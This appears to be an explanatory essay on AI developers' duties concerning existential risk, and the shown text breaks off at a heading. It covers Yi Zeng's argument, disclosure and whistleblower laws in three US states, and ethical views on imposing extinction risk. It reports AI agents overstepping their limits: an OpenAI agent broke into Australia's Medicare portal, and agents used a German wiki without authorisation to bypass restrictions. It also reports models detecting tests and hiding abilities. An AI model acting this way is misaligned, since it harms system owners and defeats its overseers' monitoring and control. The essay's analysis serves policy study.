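# Developers' duty to prevent existential risk from AI, and how global cooperation on AI safety could be organised

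## Yi Zeng's 2023 argument and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For decades the usual examples were nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies joined researchers in naming advanced AI as another possible source. A handful of companies build advanced AI systems whose worst failures would affect everyone. Philosophers, engineers and diplomats now disagree about what those companies owe the rest of humanity, and whether any one country could enforce those obligations.

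Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made his argument in an essay of fewer than a thousand words for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published it on 4 June 2023. Zeng claimed that everyone has a right to know the risks of AI, that developers (the organisations that train AI models) must keep AI from posing an existential risk, and that this requires a global mechanism in which every country takes part. One sentence of the essay contains at least two incompatible accounts of the developers' duty.

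### The two appeals behind the essay

Zeng was responding to two public appeals of that spring. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March. Its signatories, now more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

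The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May and committed its signatories to much less. Its single sentence states that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It sets no standard of safety and does not specify who must mitigate the risk. This may help explain why its signatories were so varied, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Zeng himself. On the same day, in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff endorsed the statement and complained that the previous two months had brought "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

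Zeng also signed the pause letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk. In his essay he defended both texts as ways to find a path to "steady and healthy development", and denied that they aimed to impede AI. He had some evidence that this framing would be more popular in China than a halt. In April 2023 his research centres had published *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), an online survey of 566 people. About 33% favoured a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would not work. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause but 81% wanted the framework. Since 92% of the respondents already knew about such models,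 the survey is weak evidence about the Chinese public.

When Zeng made his argument, he already sat on China's national committee for AI governance. Six weeks later he briefed the UN Security Council at what Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as the Council's first formal meeting on AI. He has since become founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and MIRI also lists him among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, says that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a possible policy priority in China by signing the Statement, though one that ranked below economic growth.

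### The argument in steps

Zeng did not number his claims. In order, they run roughly as follows:

1. Most people develop and use AI to benefit humanity and enjoy its advantages. They do not do it to introduce risks, least of all existential ones.
2. So all of human society has a right to know the potential risks of AI.
3. So developers have an obligation to ensure that AI poses no existential risk, at least by minimising the possibility of such a risk together with everyone who has a stake in AI.
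4. So the world needs a mechanism for collaboration among all countries, for which Zeng suggested a Global AI Safety Committee.

In the essay, Zeng introduces both the right to know and the duty with a single "therefore", so he does not derive the duty from the right. That would be a bad derivation anyway, because a developer could satisfy everyone's right to know about a large danger by publishing an honest account of it, without reducing the danger.

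The fourth step relies on further factual claims. Zeng wrote that the race to develop AI was in full swing while safety work was "stretched thin", and that networks could magnify a failure globally. Someone could fully accept that developers have this duty and still doubt that a body of all countries is the way to make them meet it.

### "Ensure" and "minimise"

A duty to ensure that AI poses no existential risk is stricter than a duty to minimise that risk. A developer fails the first duty if any risk remains, however hard it tried, but meets the second once it can reduce the risk no further, however much remains. Suppose, for illustration, that a company estimates a 2 in 100 chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe, and that taking every known precaution would lower this to 1 in 1,000. The company would minimise the risk by taking them, but a duty to ensure there is none would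 still forbid it to build the model.

Zeng joined the two verbs with "at least through", which allows minimising to be either the means of ensuring or a fallback for when ensuring fails. "Minimise" is also ambiguous, because a minimum depends on the options. If one option is not to build the model, a developer minimises the risk from its own work by not building it, and the duty to minimise becomes the stricter duty to ensure. The duty does not affect whether to build at all if the options are only different ways of building. Most of the practical disagreement about developers' obligations is over whether not building counts as an option.

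Zeng placed the duty to "ensure" on developers alone, but he described minimising as a joint effort, and his list of stakeholders includes users, deployers, governments, the public and the media. Sharing a duty makes it easier to carry out, but it also lets each party evade its part by blaming the others for what was left undone.

His later remarks partly clarify what he meant. At a panel in the US Capitol in April 2026, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said that it may be impossible to build AI with a mathematical proof of complete safety, and that the task is to "maximize the level of safety". He cited Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Alan Turing, who showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether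 it will ever halt. These results don't fully support his claim, because Turing's concerns all programs at once, and engineers do prove useful properties of particular ones. The more immediate obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of "safe" for a general-purpose model, or a method for checking billions of learned parameters against one.

Still, if nobody can guarantee safety today, whatever the reason, a developer with a duty to ensure it can comply only by not developing the AI. Zeng accepts this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. At the same panel he backed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. For powerful AI short of superintelligence, he seems to have settled on the term "minimise".

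### The premise Zeng left out

Step 3, a claim about what developers must do, doesn't follow from step 1, a claim about what people want, without a moral premise connecting them. People may also accept a risk they don't want. Millions of people drive despite the chance of a crash, and few conclude that carmakers must guarantee a world without crashes. In Zeng's survey, 86% of respondents expected large AI models to affect society positively. Some of them might knowingly take a small risk for that benefit, and others might not.

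Several premises could fill the hole, and each produces a different duty:

- On the strict view, no developer may impose a risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it.
- On the conditional view, a developer may build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far) if it reduces the risk as far as it can.
- On the sceptical view, existential risk from AI is too uncertain to give developers any duty beyond the ordinary ones, such as reasonable care over a product.

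The part of Zeng's sentence before the comma fits the strict view, and the part after it fits the conditional view. The sceptical view is the only one he clearly does not hold. The likelihood of a catastrophe matters to all of these views, but least to the strict one.

### Which risks Zeng had in mind

Zeng sorted existential risks by when they would arise. He attributed the long-term risk to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and to superintelligence, which might see humans as humans see ants and compete with them for resources. He attributed the short-term risk to the systems of 2023, which he regarded as information-processing tools that only seem intelligent and so err in ways people cannot predict. Such a system, with no understanding of life and death, might take part in an operation that threatens human survival, and people might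 not notice in time. He also listed autonomous weapons, deliberate misuse, and AI that exploits human hostility and prejudice as risks.

Zeng thought the short-term risk more urgent because existing systems were already in use and their risk was "nearly impossible to predict and control", whereas people might be ready for superintelligence if research on it started at once. But in his briefing to the Security Council that July, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, which his research centre published (2023), he said that giving a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind may take decades. Work that may take decades and has an unknown deadline is urgent now, even if the danger comes later. Zeng also did not explain, except in the case of weapons, how an error in an existing system could lead to extinction. An unpredictable error can kill on a vast scale only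 if somebody has connected the system to something capable of doing so.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and shows signs of improving itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), from the same month, describes companies releasing ever more powerful models that they admit they may be unable to control.

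Zeng's emphasis has also shifted. In a February 2026 interview with China Daily, he said that developers can handle short-term problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated cycles of attack, defence and evaluation, and he emphasised keeping a superintelligence's goals consistent with human values. But of the short-term risks he had listed, leaks and disinformation were never the existential ones, and two months later at the Capitol he still said that catastrophe does not require superintelligence.

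His short-term category combines two dangers that most later writers separate. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes them by where the danger starts, which is outside the system in misuse and inside it in loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, likewise classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. The difference matters for the developers' duty because misuse involves another wrongdoer, such as a terrorist, whose actions come between the developer's and the harm. If the model itself escapes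 control, there may be nobody besides the developer to blame, except perhaps a careless deployer.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), covers any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reproduces a stricter definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The same paper notes that even an irreversible loss would not always end in extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that people could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption. Loss of control is therefore one route to existential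 catastrophe, and a person can worry about either without the other.

### From a moral duty to a rule

Zeng's "obligation" was a moral one, and a government that wanted to make it law would first have to say which models it covers. The pause letter used a named model, GPT-4, as its threshold, and the most advanced models have long since surpassed it. Another option is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is an increasingly rough guide to danger because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements come more and more from techniques applied after the initial training. A capability threshold, which triggers extra duties when a model reaches a stated level of ability, tracks the danger more closely but requires somebody to test for that ability.

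If the developer does that testing alone, it is judging its own work. The pause letter therefore demands independent evaluation, meaning testing by people who do not work for the developer and who have enough access to the model to judge its risks. However, Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so even independent testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

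A company or government can drop a voluntary pledge without breaking the law, while a binding rule creates a legal duty for those who accept it. The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk were not binding. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of frontier models. Most such measures were still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Zeng wanted every country to be part of his global mechanism, but he did not say whether it could order a developer to stop.

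## The public's right to know about AI risk

Zeng based the right to know the risks of AI on the premise that most people want AI to benefit humanity. This premise explains why people would want the information, but not why anyone owes it to them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was just as brief about why it had published the Statement on AI Risk, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* (2023).

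Arguments for the public's right to know can appeal to at least three things: consent, democracy and the effect of disclosure on developers. These arguments support disclosing different information to different people.

### Why developers might owe the public this information

The argument from consent is that people exposed to a danger need the facts to accept it or protect themselves. The argument works well when they can act on what they learn. Someone who finds out that the factory next door stores chlorine can move away, or at least shut the windows when the siren sounds. A government agency that learns an AI agent has found a security flaw in its website can fix it.

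But nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction. A person who learns that a company puts this risk at 2% can't decline it, so a developer doesn't obtain anyone's consent by publishing its risk estimates. Some of the argument still holds, because doctors also tell patients about illnesses they can't treat, and people may reasonably plan their lives differently once they know. For that, they need a credible overall estimate more than the test results of each model, and they need to know how rough the estimate is. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, told Vincent he was shocked less by how little researchers understand AI than by the public's ignorance of this.

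The democratic argument is that citizens need to know about a risk to govern it. For existential risk, this is probably the strongest of the three arguments, because voters who can't refuse a risk individually can still elect a government that restricts it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to officials, who cannot decide what regulation should target if they don't know how developers design and use their models. It cites the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose foundation models.

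Democracies do govern some things that most citizens can't see, such as intelligence agencies, by letting a few cleared officials see them. So this argument supports full disclosure to a regulator, and enough disclosure to the public for voters to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. It also doesn't easily support the universal right that Zeng claimed, because only a few countries have frontier developers to regulate. An Australian who learns of a danger at a Californian company has no vote in California.

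The third argument is that developers will be more careful if others can see what they do. This is an empirical claim, and if it is false, the argument supports no right to know. Kolt and colleagues think that mandatory reporting of safety tests could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, and that scrutiny would push less cautious developers to copy more cautious ones. But they also warn that developers who must disclose their test results may test less rigorously, since a company that never looks for a dangerous ability has nothing to report. They suggest shielding developers from legal liability for what they report. That should produce more reports, although fear of liability is also a reason to be careful. Requiring developers to run the tests, as well as report the results, would address the problem more directly.

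### Rights to know about older hazards

The US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Act requires companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they store above set quantities, and to report certain accidental releases immediately. Many companies also report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site. Reported releases fell considerably over the following decade. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall, though it is hard to say how much of it came from publicity, because other regulations tightened in the same period and some companies changed how they estimated their releases.

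The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a UN treaty among mostly European states, gives anyone, regardless of citizenship or residence, a right to request environmental information from public authorities without explaining why they want it. Authorities may refuse some requests to protect commercial secrets, but if a threat to health or the environment is imminent, they must immediately give the public any information they hold that would help people protect themselves. The Convention mainly binds authorities, so similar rules would do little to inform the public about AI risk as long as developers know far more than governments do.

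Several features of the 1986 Act carry over to AI. A chemical plant has to report what it stores even if it has never had an accident, and by analogy a developer would report a dangerous capability when it found one, without waiting for somebody to get hurt. The Act also has a workable rule for trade secrets. A company may withhold the exact name of a chemical if it justifies this to the Environmental Protection Agency, but it must still describe the hazard, and it must give the name to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient.

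The methods used to measure chemical hazards don't transfer well to AI. A plant manager can weigh chlorine and look up how toxic it is, but a developer may not know what its model can do, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The people a model puts at risk may also live far from its developer, unlike a plant's neighbours, because an agent with internet access can reach a server on another continent.

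Secrecy isn't a new problem, but it is harder for AI. In 1999 the US Congress restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios, for fear that terrorists would use them to choose targets, but it still let people read paper copies in government reading rooms. Some facts about an AI model, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of it, would be more useful to an attacker than those scenarios.

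### What developers could disclose, and to whom

The usual reply to worries about secrecy is tiered disclosure, in which each recipient gets the information it can use and be trusted to protect. In Kolt and colleagues' version, governments receive the most, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about a model's architecture, data or training methods. Developers receive reports only if they contribute their own, so that none can benefit without taking part. The scheme could make AI safer, but it would not satisfy the public's right to know, because the general public is not a recipient.

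Adding the public as another tier gives different answers for different kinds of information:

- Safety plans describe how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Apart from security details they contain little that a competitor or attacker could use, so everyone can have them.
- With test results, the public can have the conclusion, for example that a model would or would not help a novice make a pathogen. Vetted evaluators need the questions, the model's answers and the methods that produced them, and publishing those could do an attacker's work.
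- Incidents and near misses concern the victim first, then the regulator, and then the public once somebody has fixed the weakness. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses.
- Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, often before releasing them or without ever doing so. Outsiders can't observe it, so a regulator depends almost entirely on what the developer reports.
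- Developers' own estimates of catastrophic risk reveal no method that anyone could steal. The public has the best claim to these, because they are what a voter would want to know first.

A developer that publishes risk estimates should say that they are guesswork. People object to publishing them mainly because of this uncertainty and because the figures could cause needless alarm. Whether the alarm is needless depends on how large the danger is, and a developer that keeps its estimate secret decides that question for everyone else while having money at stake in the answer. The risk of alarm is a better reason to delay an alarming report briefly, so that a regulator can check it, than to withhold it.

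Trade secrets are harder to deal with because safety information and commercial information overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and part of what makes the product good, and Kolt and colleagues admit that they offer no precise boundary between the two kinds of information. Somebody has to draw it case by case, and a developer that does so alone can hide embarrassing facts along with commercially valuable ones.

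Tiered disclosure also requires a competent government. Kolt and colleagues want the agencies that receive disclosures to have good information security, technical expertise, the legal power to respond and independence from the industry. An agency with poor security would in one respect be worse than none, because a thief could steal every developer's most dangerous findings from one place.

### What three American states require

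California was the first state to enact disclosure duties for frontier developers, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

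California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Human extinction would exceed that threshold, but the law does not require developers to estimate how likely extinction is.

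Developers must publish these summaries when they release a model to third parties. For risks from internal use, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. Californians cannot obtain these reports through public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish only an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

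New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53 but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also add reporting requirements by regulation. Lawmakers dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

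Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law generally takes effect in January 2027 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one of the three laws to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the text of the law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, if necessary on the developer's premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

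California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted original for five years, but no outsider has to read it. In Illinois an auditor reads the unredacted version, although even the state's emergency agency and Attorney General receive only a redacted audit report. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass every year by following a weak safety plan.

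The penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines. The three laws impose duties on developers, but none gives members of the public a way to demand information that a developer should have published. By contrast, the Aarhus Convention lets people seek a review when an authority ignores their request, and the 1986 chemicals Act allows citizens' lawsuits.

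### Protection for employees who warn

Employees are the people most likely to notice when the written reports leave something out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

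SB 53 meets part of this. It protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar protections, but without that rule on proof.

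Both laws limit these special protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on older whistleblower laws, which mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. The laws also limit who may receive the warning. California protects warnings to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company. Illinois adds its emergency agency. Neither law protects telling the public, which was the final step in the 2024 letter. There is a case for that limit, since an employee might misjudge a danger or publish something that helps attackers. But it leaves employees with no other protected way to raise a concern if the officials on the list do nothing.

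### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia tests these laws. Early on 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament.

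OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to the email, the agent had run commands on the server without a password, read some of its internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Agency staff first noticed the email on the afternoon of 11 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

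The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it almost certainly did not require a report. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The breach was arguably an unsupervised cyberattack, but it fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way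 that materially increases catastrophic risk. Reports describe the agent getting past the portal's defences, but not deceiving OpenAI.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their laws would not have covered the breach either. Even if it had qualified, the reports would have gone to American state officials:

| Law | In force at the time | Deadline | First recipient | Latest due date, had the breach qualified |
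|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident occurred | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 15 August |

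None of these officials would have had to tell Australia. SB 53 and SB 315 allow them to forward reports to their own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies. The New York State Senate bill lets the state choose whether to forward reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. SB 53 itself would not have protected an OpenAI employee who contacted the Australian government in August, because foreign governments are not on its list of recipients.

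How OpenAI classifies an incident affects what the public learns about it. When its agents used a German wiki without authorisation to store information and coordinate, the company treated this as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It had classed its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a security incident, and said it disclosed the attack the day after investigating, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI conceded that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing misalignment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like those on the wiki, though the EU's AI Act might, according to the same article. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* (2026)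 that people were relying on "the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening.

Johnston wants legislators to expand the current laws, and the Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The Medicare case suggests a fairly simple addition. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system without permission should have to tell the owner within 72 hours of finding out, whether or not anyone was harmed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August. Telling the owner privately lets it repair the system without revealing the weakness to attackers. But the rule would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks between the breach and OpenAI's record of it. To shorten that gap, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens.

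## The view that no developer may impose a risk of extinction

On the strict view, a developer has no right to train a model that it believes might kill everyone, even if it complies with every disclosure law, because the people who would die have not agreed to the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström comes close to this view in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), although he accepts that some risks are too small to matter.

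### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström asks the reader to imagine a taxi ride with two close relatives. The bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Releasing it would give many millions of people a useful product, at some risk that the model would take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone.

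OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no such catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence that the decision was right, because a driver who jumps the gap also survives 99 times out of 100.

Häggström names three ways in which the cases differ:

- The passenger knows that the chance of a crash is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model.
- Far more is at stake with AI. GPT-5 could do vastly more good than five saved minutes, but eight billion people could die instead of four.
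- The driver asks the passengers for permission. Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

He thinks that each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The difference in permission clearly does. But an unknown probability might be well below 1%, and larger benefits are normally a reason to accept more risk.

Because the risk is uncertain, Häggström places the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before a release that the risk is small. An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, supports him. A man who has checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because higher stakes call for better evidence. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*,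 even Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), an investor in AI companies, wants the people who say that everything is fine to carry this burden.

Häggström argues that developers can't currently prove their models are safe. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet after release, and testers can't rely on the results unless they know the model isn't hiding its abilities. Testers also have to run a model inside the company to find out whether it is safe to run. Doing so can already cause harm, as when an internal agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

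He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. The companies may be acting on the belief that somebody else would build it anyway, but he does not think this excuses them. His argument also depends on the factual premises that machines far more capable than people are possible, that they may come soon, and that they may pursue goals hostile to human welfare unless developers find a way to prevent it.

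### How small a risk would be small enough

Häggström does not defend the strict view in its literal form, which forbids any chance of extinction. He wouldn't object to a manoeuvre in traffic that had a 1 in 10^30 chance of killing him. Crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, since a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. So some level of risk must be acceptable, but it is difficult to say what that level is.

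A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die). Häggström gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can produce absurd results. If the calculation includes everyone who might ever live on Earth, which one cautious estimate puts at 10^16 people, the same risk means 10 billion expected lives lost. With estimates that include the settlement of other galaxies, even a 1 in 10^30 chance of extinction becomes intolerable, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street.

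The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He set his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his own figure, but he thinks the present risk is in double-digit percentages and far above any level he would accept.

He also warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. This calculation overstates the risk from minor updates, which probably add much less risk than a large jump in capability. But a limit still has to cover the total risk from all developers over time, because each company could keep every new model under the limit while their combined risk went far over it.

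### Driving, flying and Hansson's rules

An obvious objection to the strict view is that it would forbid driving and flying, which put strangers at risk without their consent. Hansson thinks that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right must sometimes be overridden because society would otherwise be impossible.

A fixed cut-off for small probabilities looks like a simple way out. Hansson rejects it, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that stealing a penny violates a person's rights as surely as stealing a fortune. A theory with no minimum size of harm has no principled minimum for probability either. Hansson instead asks what could justify exposing a particular person, and improves his answer in steps:

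1. The benefits to society outweigh the risk. This lets a factory poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gains enough.
2. The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk to her. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing when a stranger drives past.
3. She may instead belong to a system in which several people face the same risk and she benefits overall. People could then allow one another to drive.
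4. She belongs to a wider system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. One person can then live near a factory whose product he never buys, while its customers live near the factory that supplies him.
5. That system is also equitable. Without this condition, a society could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

Driving and flying can plausibly meet the fifth condition. Nearly everyone gains from roads, if only because lorries bring their food, and people under a flight path bear a small risk and can take flights themselves. Frontier AI has a weaker claim to meet the condition, because a farmer who never uses a chatbot would bear the same risk of extinction as OpenAI's shareholders but receive a tiny share of the gains. If developers spread the benefits widely enough, Hansson's rule might permit some risk of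 extinction. The rule is therefore more permissive than the strict view, but it still requires a developer to justify the risk to the farmer, not just to show that the world gains on average.

Averages are also less useful for judging extinction risk than for judging traffic risk. Hansson points out that minimising expected deaths is a good policy for road safety because accidents are so numerous that chance evens out. Chance does not even out in this way for nuclear war or extinction. After a crash, survivors can also compensate the victims and redesign the junction, but an extinction would leave nobody to do either.

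The objection succeeds against a ban on every conceivable risk, but it is much weaker against a ban on substantial risks of extinction, because a person can consistently support that ban while accepting the small risk that driving to work imposes on others.

### Whose consent would count

The strict view permits a risk if the people exposed to it have agreed. In medicine, this means each patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could veto an AI model, somebody would certainly do so. The same rule would let anyone veto a dam, a vaccine programme or a neighbour's coal fire, and Hansson warns that it would create "a society of stalemates".

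Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts this helps, because cautious people and risk-takers would agree to different things, and nobody has shown that they would settle on one answer.

Häggström admits that medical consent fits large engineering projects poorly, and asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. Democratic consent is more practical, but weaker than the strict view's wording suggests, because a majority that votes to accept the risk does not have the agreement of the people it outvotes. Democracies regularly impose serious risks on minorities, for instance by going to war, but those minorities can at least vote, while people abroad cannot.

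Children and people not yet born can't consent to the risk. Parents make risky decisions for their children, so perhaps they could speak for them here. But if humanity dies out, the unborn will never exist, and it is hard to say that a developer has violated the rights of somebody who never lives. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit would reply that the loss of all future generations is terrible even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Häggström has some sympathy with this but considers it an impractical detour, since an AI that kills everyone alive is bad enough. A catastrophe that people survived would be different, because their descendants would exist and would live in a permanently ruined world they never agreed to.

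### A 1% risk compared with a regulator's limits

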